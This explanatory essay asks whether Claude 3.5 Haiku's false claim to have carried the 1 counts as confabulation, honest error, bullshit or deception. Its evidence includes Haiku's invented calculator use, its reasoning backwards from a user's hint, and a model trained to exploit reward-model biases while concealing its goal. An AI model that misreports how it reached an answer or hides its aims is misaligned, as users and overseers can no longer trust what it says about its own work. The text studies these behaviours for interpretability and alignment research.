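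Linear maps can mislead too. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even a rotation can combine a direction that affects the output with a neuron that does nothing, and treat the mixture as a single feature. The paper's example concerns grammar, where a map could make it look as if the gender of a subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The same thing could happen with a carry. Suppose a neuron x is 1 when a sum has a carry and 0 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network reads it. A direction y holds the estimate, which does affect the answer. A map could replace them with

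m = x + y

r = x − y

and label m "the carry". Now take 42 + 53, which also makes 95 but without a carry, and copy its m into the run on 36 + 59. The estimates are the same, so m falls by 1 while r stays where it was. But y = (m − r) / 2, so y falls by a half. The exchange has lowered the estimate, and if that is enough to change the answer to 85, the carry method appears to pass in a network that never used a carry. Changing x alone would expose the mistake, because nothing would happen.

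### A rule for calling a description false

A fair verdict starts by settling what the description claims. If it is a justification or a method to follow, the circuits are irrelevant to it. If it is an account of how the model reached its answer, each clause should predict what happens when researchers change the thing that the clause names. The verdict then depends on the result:

- The description is *false* if an adequate test contradicts a prediction. An adequate test uses a simple map, checks that the part it changes really affects the answer, and can detect the step in a network known to have it. The small transformers with carry circuits would serve for this last check.
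- It is *incomplete* if its predictions hold but researchers can also change the answer through something that it leaves out.
- It is *at another level* if it makes no prediction about the procedure and so fits any way of getting the same answer.

If nobody has run an adequate test, the verdict stays open. For 36 + 59, the rule sorts some possible replies from Haiku as follows:

| Possible reply | Verdict |
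|---|---|
| "I worked out the sum of the two numbers." | True, but at the computational level |
| "I used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5." | True as far as it goes, but incomplete |
| "I estimated the total and found the last digit separately." | True of the main pathways; leaves out a third, of moderate precision |
| "I carried the 1." | Probably false |

Haiku probably didn't carry the 1, because its answer stayed in the nineties when researchers disrupted the ones column, but the features they traced don't capture everything the model computes. A more direct test would be to replace the last digits inside the model with those of 31 and 42. If Haiku then answered 83 instead of 93, it probably did carry the 1.

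## Confabulation, honest error, bullshit or deception

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but it probably hadn't. That doesn't tell us whether Haiku was mistaken, made something up or misled the user. Similarly, four pupils who all estimated the sum might each tell their teacher, "I carried the 1," but for different reasons.

Suppose a teacher asks four pupils how they worked out a sum. The first doesn't know, but a plausible method comes to mind and she mistakes it for a memory, which is *confabulation*. The second remembers carrying because he has confused this sum with an earlier one. This is an *honest error*, since he believes what he says and has some reason to, though a bad one. The third says whatever will satisfy the teacher, without caring whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls *bullshit*. The fourth knows that he estimated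 but wants the teacher to think he carried, which is *deception*.

The categories overlap. Someone who confabulates usually believes what she says, so she is also making an honest error, but she didn't base that belief on evidence. Bullshit may be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is up to. For example, a pupil who explains how she did a sum only to satisfy the teacher is pretending to report her method, even if her explanation happens to be right.

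To apply these words to a model, researchers first need to know whether it represents its real method in a form that could guide what it writes. A representation that only helps to produce the sum isn't enough, because models can use information that they can't put into words. Researchers would then need to know what the reply depends on:

| Label | Is the real method available to the reply? | Test |
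|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | Make the method available, and the reply should become true |
| Honest error | No, but a mistaken record is | Change the record, and the reply should change to match |
| Bullshit | Perhaps, but it makes no difference | Make the method available, and the reply should still be whatever suits the reader |
| Deception | Yes | Remove the reason to mislead, and the true method should come out |

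No one appears to have run these tests on a model's explanation of a sum.

### Confabulation in people

Neurologists call it "confabulation" when patients with memory loss fill the gaps with invented memories. Psychologists have found that healthy people do something similar when they explain their own choices.

The classic paper is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In its best-known example, 52 people judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

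Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the mental processes behind their choices, and explain those choices with general theories about why people choose things. As evidence, they noted that observers who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same reasons as its participants. Blandfort and Pawar found the same pattern in language models, which predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

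But the stocking result doesn't show that any particular person was wrong. Šekrst and Geld mention Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that the effect of position exists only across the group. Suppose that 40 percent of people chose the pair on the right, and 25 percent would have chosen it wherever it lay. Then most of the people who chose it were correct to deny that its position had influenced them, but nobody can tell which ones. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

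Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients avoids the problem of group averages. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of these patients' brains. Each half sees only one side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can speak. In a well-known demonstration, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. The patient then had to choose related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

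The speaking half of his brain had not seen the picture of snow. It saw his hand pointing to a shovel and came up with a reason that fitted the claw. The experimenters knew the real reason because they had shown the snow to the other half.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did something similar with healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On six trials, they then showed the participant the chosen photograph again and asked for the reasons, but on three of those six they used a conjuring trick to swap it for the rejected one.

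Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the substitutions at the time. The figure was no more than 26 percent even when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Everyone else explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. NEJM Clinician connects the result with Gazzaniga's hypothesis that an "interpreter" in the left side of the brain tries to make sense of events, even if it gets the reasons wrong.

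This phenomenon, *choice blindness*, isn't easy to detect from the explanations alone. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared what participants said about real and substituted choices. Šekrst and Geld report that the study found few systematic differences in the language.

People can combine real access to their decision-making with guesswork in the same explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to measure the evidence behind a decision. Participants' reports drew on both that evidence and what the experimenters told them they had chosen, and misleading feedback had more influence when the evidence was weak.

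### How far the parallel goes

The stocking experiment closely resembles the one in which Eftekharizadeh added an expert's false recommendation to a question. In both, the cause was visible and changed many answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed something like choice blindness. When researchers began its reply with the option it had rejected, it usually argued for that option.

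Models don't always accept a substitution. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter made Claude Opus 4.1 begin a reply with "bread", a word unrelated to the prompt. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. When the experimenter inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the part of the conversation before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

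The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Its false claim in the second case fits the definition of an honest error well, because the model based its report on a false record that the experimenter had planted. According to the paper, such abilities are unreliable and introspection still usually fails, but the result shows that a model's account of its own output can depend on more than the text.

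The split-brain comparison has a different weakness. Gazzaniga's patient couldn't have reported the snowy scene, because the surgeon had cut the connection to the half of his brain that could speak. Nobody has found a similar cut in Haiku, so information about its method may still have been available when it wrote the explanation. To establish that Haiku confabulated, researchers would have to show that this information wasn't available in a usable form.

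Arithmetic is also a task that people can often describe well. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reports of what a person was paying attention to during a task from explanations that require further inference. Someone who carries a 1 on paper attends to it and can report it immediately afterwards, but the reason for preferring one pair of stockings is much harder to observe. Haiku failed at the first kind of report, which people find easier. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism and Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports as typical of the polarised debate about introspection, but the two positions partly concern different kinds of report.

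The timing of the question matters too. Šekrst and Geld cite an analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but being asked to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance. Asking a model to explain its method before it answers might likewise change the method. Haiku was asked after it had answered, so the request couldn't have affected how it added.

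### Three false accounts from Haiku

There is almost no evidence that Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was deceptive. For it to be deception, the forward passes that produced the explanation must have had access to the estimate, and something must have led Haiku to hide it. Researchers have shown neither, and it is hard to see what Haiku would gain. For it to be an honest error, the model must have contained a record of carrying the 1, and nobody has found one. The remaining possibilities are confabulation and bullshit, and the published experiments don't distinguish between them.

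Haiku's claim to have used a calculator to find a cosine is different, because Haiku probably had relevant information. If a user had asked whether it had access to a calculator, it might well have correctly answered no. The claim would then contradict something Haiku could state, so ignorance would be a poor excuse. Lindsey and colleagues call the claim bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

The evidence suggests that Haiku guessed the number, but it doesn't show what Haiku represented about its tools when it wrote "calculator". Researchers could check whether features representing the lack of a calculator were active at that point. If they were active but had no effect on the claim, that would support calling the claim bullshit. If they were inactive, Haiku might simply have continued as people's worked solutions often do, and "confabulation" would be a better description.

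Haiku got a cosine of 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. This clearly affected what it wrote, but its account didn't mention it. Lindsey and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*. The example also shows how bullshit can be true, since 0.8 may well be roughly correct even though Haiku was misleading about where the number came from.

This is closer to deception than the carry reply is, because the real source of the number was active and controlled the output. But there is no evidence that Haiku represented what the user would believe, or chose its wording to influence that belief. Worked solutions normally state the cosine before multiplying it, so Haiku could have followed that format without aiming to hide the hint.

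### A model trained to hide a goal

A better candidate for deception is a model that Marks and colleagues trained to pursue a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues summarise its training and trace some of its circuits.

The goal concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's replies during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on text about a fictional study that described biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also became more likely to exploit others that appeared only in the text. For example, it began to end poems with an extra verse about having written them, because the fictional study said that reward models liked this. The same training penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it kept its motives secret when asked.

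Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only when the text mentioned the fictional study or the biases it described. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the format of a conversation with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, but without that format it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Several other features related to the biases behaved similarly.

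The researchers then suppressed these features to see whether they affected what the model wrote:

| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The figures for the law-school question come from 50 replies. The result was less clear-cut for a question about the best ingredient for soup. The model gave the one-word answer "Chocolate", but most of the support for this came from pathways that didn't involve the bias features. Marks and colleagues had directly trained the model to recommend chocolate, and it seems to have learned this partly as a habit. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The explanation "I said chocolate because reward models like it" would therefore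 leave out much of the mechanism, even for this model.

This is a better candidate for deception than Haiku's account of its sum, for two reasons. The features for the biases were active when the model read about those biases, so the model represented the hidden content in a form clearly connected to language, whereas Haiku's estimate might exist only as a step in its arithmetic. The hidden content also influenced the model's behaviour in many kinds of conversation, including ones where the user had no reason to suspect it.

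The models' training also differed. Ordinary training doesn't specifically penalize Haiku for describing its addition correctly, but Marks and colleagues' model lost reward when it mentioned the biases, so its training directly taught it to leave them out.

This still falls short of proof. The interventions changed poems and advice, and Lindsey and colleagues do not describe a graph of the model denying its goal. A penalty could teach a model to avoid certain words without giving it any representation of what the user would believe. Failing to mention a motive is also not a lie, though denying it would be.

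Researchers could ask the model why it added the extra verse, then undo only the effect of the penalty and ask again. If the model then described the biases, it had been able to report them all along. If it still gave an innocent reason, the penalty might not have hidden anything, because the model might never have connected the biases with its own explanations. To establish intent, researchers would also need evidence that the model chose its words because of how a reader would understand them.

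Šekrst and Geld report that an automated auditor identified the cause of this model's behaviour without seeing its training data, by using a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into English. But they point out that researchers could confirm the result only because they had planted the goal. With an ordinary model, nobody would have a known answer to check the result against.

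### Is all of it bullshit?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output in general is bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes their distinction between hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that a chatbot produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design gives it the aim of producing convincing text, true or not.

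On this view, false statements shouldn't have a special word, because a chatbot produces true statements by the same process. The view has an advantage over calling false statements "confabulation", which suggests that something has gone wrong.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on human preferences creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". People reward a model for seeming helpful, fluent and polite, so on this account, making a reply more truthful doesn't increase its reward.

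This claim is too strong if it covers everything a model writes. Human raters can check many facts, and developers also reward models for correct answers to maths problems. Haiku's answer of 95 depends on the numbers in the question, and would normally change to the right answer if they changed. Its "known answer" features affect whether it answers a question about a person or declines. These mechanisms are imperfect, but they suggest that the model is not entirely indifferent to the truth.

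The argument is much stronger for self-descriptions, because raters can't check whether Haiku carried the 1. The same training could produce both Haiku's answer and its explanation, and only the explanation would be bullshit.

*Machine Bullshit* proposes a way to measure indifference, the *Bullshit Index*. It compares how confident the model is internally that each statement is true with whether the model claims that it is true:

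index = 1 − |correlation between internal confidence and claims|

If a model always claims what it takes to be true, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it always claims the opposite, the correlation is −1 and the index is still 0, because consistent lies also depend on what the model takes to be true. If its claims are unrelated to its confidence, the index is 1. The paper reports that models became more indifferent to the truth after training on human preferences.

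The index can't yet classify the carry reply. Researchers would first have to measure, across many sums, how confident Haiku was that it had carried. If Haiku said every time that it had carried, the correlation would be undefined because its claims wouldn't vary. The paper also counts *paltering*, misleading someone with a true statement, as a form of bullshit. Paltering seems closer to deception, because someone who picks a true statement in order to mislead is paying close attention to the truth.

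### A character who learned addition at school

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should understand chatbots as playing characters. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say that it is thinking of an object without having chosen one, because that is what a player says at that point in the game. If the user regenerates its final reply, it may reveal a different object.

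"I carried the 1" could also be a line spoken in character. The assistant character talks like an educated person, and an educated person learned to add at school. An actor who says on stage that he grew up in Denmark is neither lying nor mistaken about his childhood. Speaking in character could also explain the calculator, which a person working on the problem might well have on the desk, and the ordinary human day that OLMo 2 described when researchers asked for its diary.

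Some support for this comes from inside the model with the hidden goal. Its bias features were active almost only in the format of a conversation with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say the model had "absorbed" the biases into its assistant character. A character can therefore correspond to something specific in a model's activations and affect what the model does.

Role play may explain where the words came from, but the user still gets a false answer. A user who asks how a chatbot got 95 usually wants to know about the system that produced the number. A theatre audience knows that the actor is acting, but nothing in Haiku's reply indicates that it describes a fictional person. The assistant character is also inconsistent, because it readily says that it is an AI, and an AI never went to school. Role play doesn't rule out deception either, because a model could play a character whose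 concealed aims really do shape the model's advice.

### Can a model without beliefs do any of these things?

All four terms seem to require a mind. An honest error requires a belief, and deception requires an intention. Confabulation requires someone who is unaware but could have been aware. Bullshit requires a speaker who is indifferent to the truth but could have cared about it, which rules out inanimate things such as rocks. If language models have no beliefs or aims, it might be better to say only that Haiku produced a false sentence. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues similarly that the word "bullshit" misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent. *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

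Researchers can distinguish the cases without settling that dispute. The tests in the table at the start of this section refer to records, available information and reasons to mislead, which could all exist in a system without consciousness. If changing a stored record changes what a model reports, "honest error" is a useful description of the mechanism even to someone who doubts that the model believes anything. The hidden-goal model and Haiku differ in ways that researchers can measure, and describing both only as producing false sentences would leave out those differences.

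A single reply still isn't enough to infer a belief, because people normally act on their beliefs in many situations. If Haiku believed it had carried the 1, it should also answer that 32 + 43 needs no carry, and perhaps predict more mistakes of its own on sums with several carries. But it could give both answers from general knowledge, so even consistent answers wouldn't establish a belief about its own method.

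*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a more neutral vocabulary. It requires an introspective report to be accurate, grounded in the state it describes, independent of what the model could infer from its own text, and derived from a *metacognitive representation*, meaning that the model registered a fact about its own state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the pattern for "love" and the model writes "I am thinking about love". The model may have begun the sentence automatically and then written "love" because the stimulation made that word likely, without first registering anything about its own state. The paper has only indirect evidence for metacognitive representations in the models it tested.

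By these criteria, Haiku's explanation probably fails on accuracy, and nobody has tested it on the other criteria. This describes the evidence fairly and attributes nothing to Haiku's mind, but it doesn't explain how the false account came about, which is why people use the other terms.

### The case for "confabulation"

"Confabulation" fits the carry reply in several ways. The explanation is fluent and plausible, and nothing suggests an attempt to mislead. Haiku seems to have given the usual method for such a sum, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people give the usual reasons for their choices. People with choice blindness also give explanations that sound much like anyone else's, so users may not be able to tell from how a model's explanation sounds whether it is accurate.

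Critics reply that a person who confabulates is filling a gap in a memory that normally works. A language model may have no memory of its method, and it writes true and false explanations in the same way. "Confabulation" also suggests that the model was trying to report what happened. These are good reasons to avoid using the word for every false statement by a chatbot. They matter less if the word implies only that an account sounds sincere but is ungrounded.

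Even in that sense, calling the carry reply "confabulation" assumes that Haiku's explanation had no access to its estimate, which nobody has shown. "Confabulation" is still the best of the four words for now, mainly because the others require more assumptions. If researchers found that the explanation did have access to the estimate and that Haiku would have given the schoolbook account anyway, "bullshit" would be more accurate.
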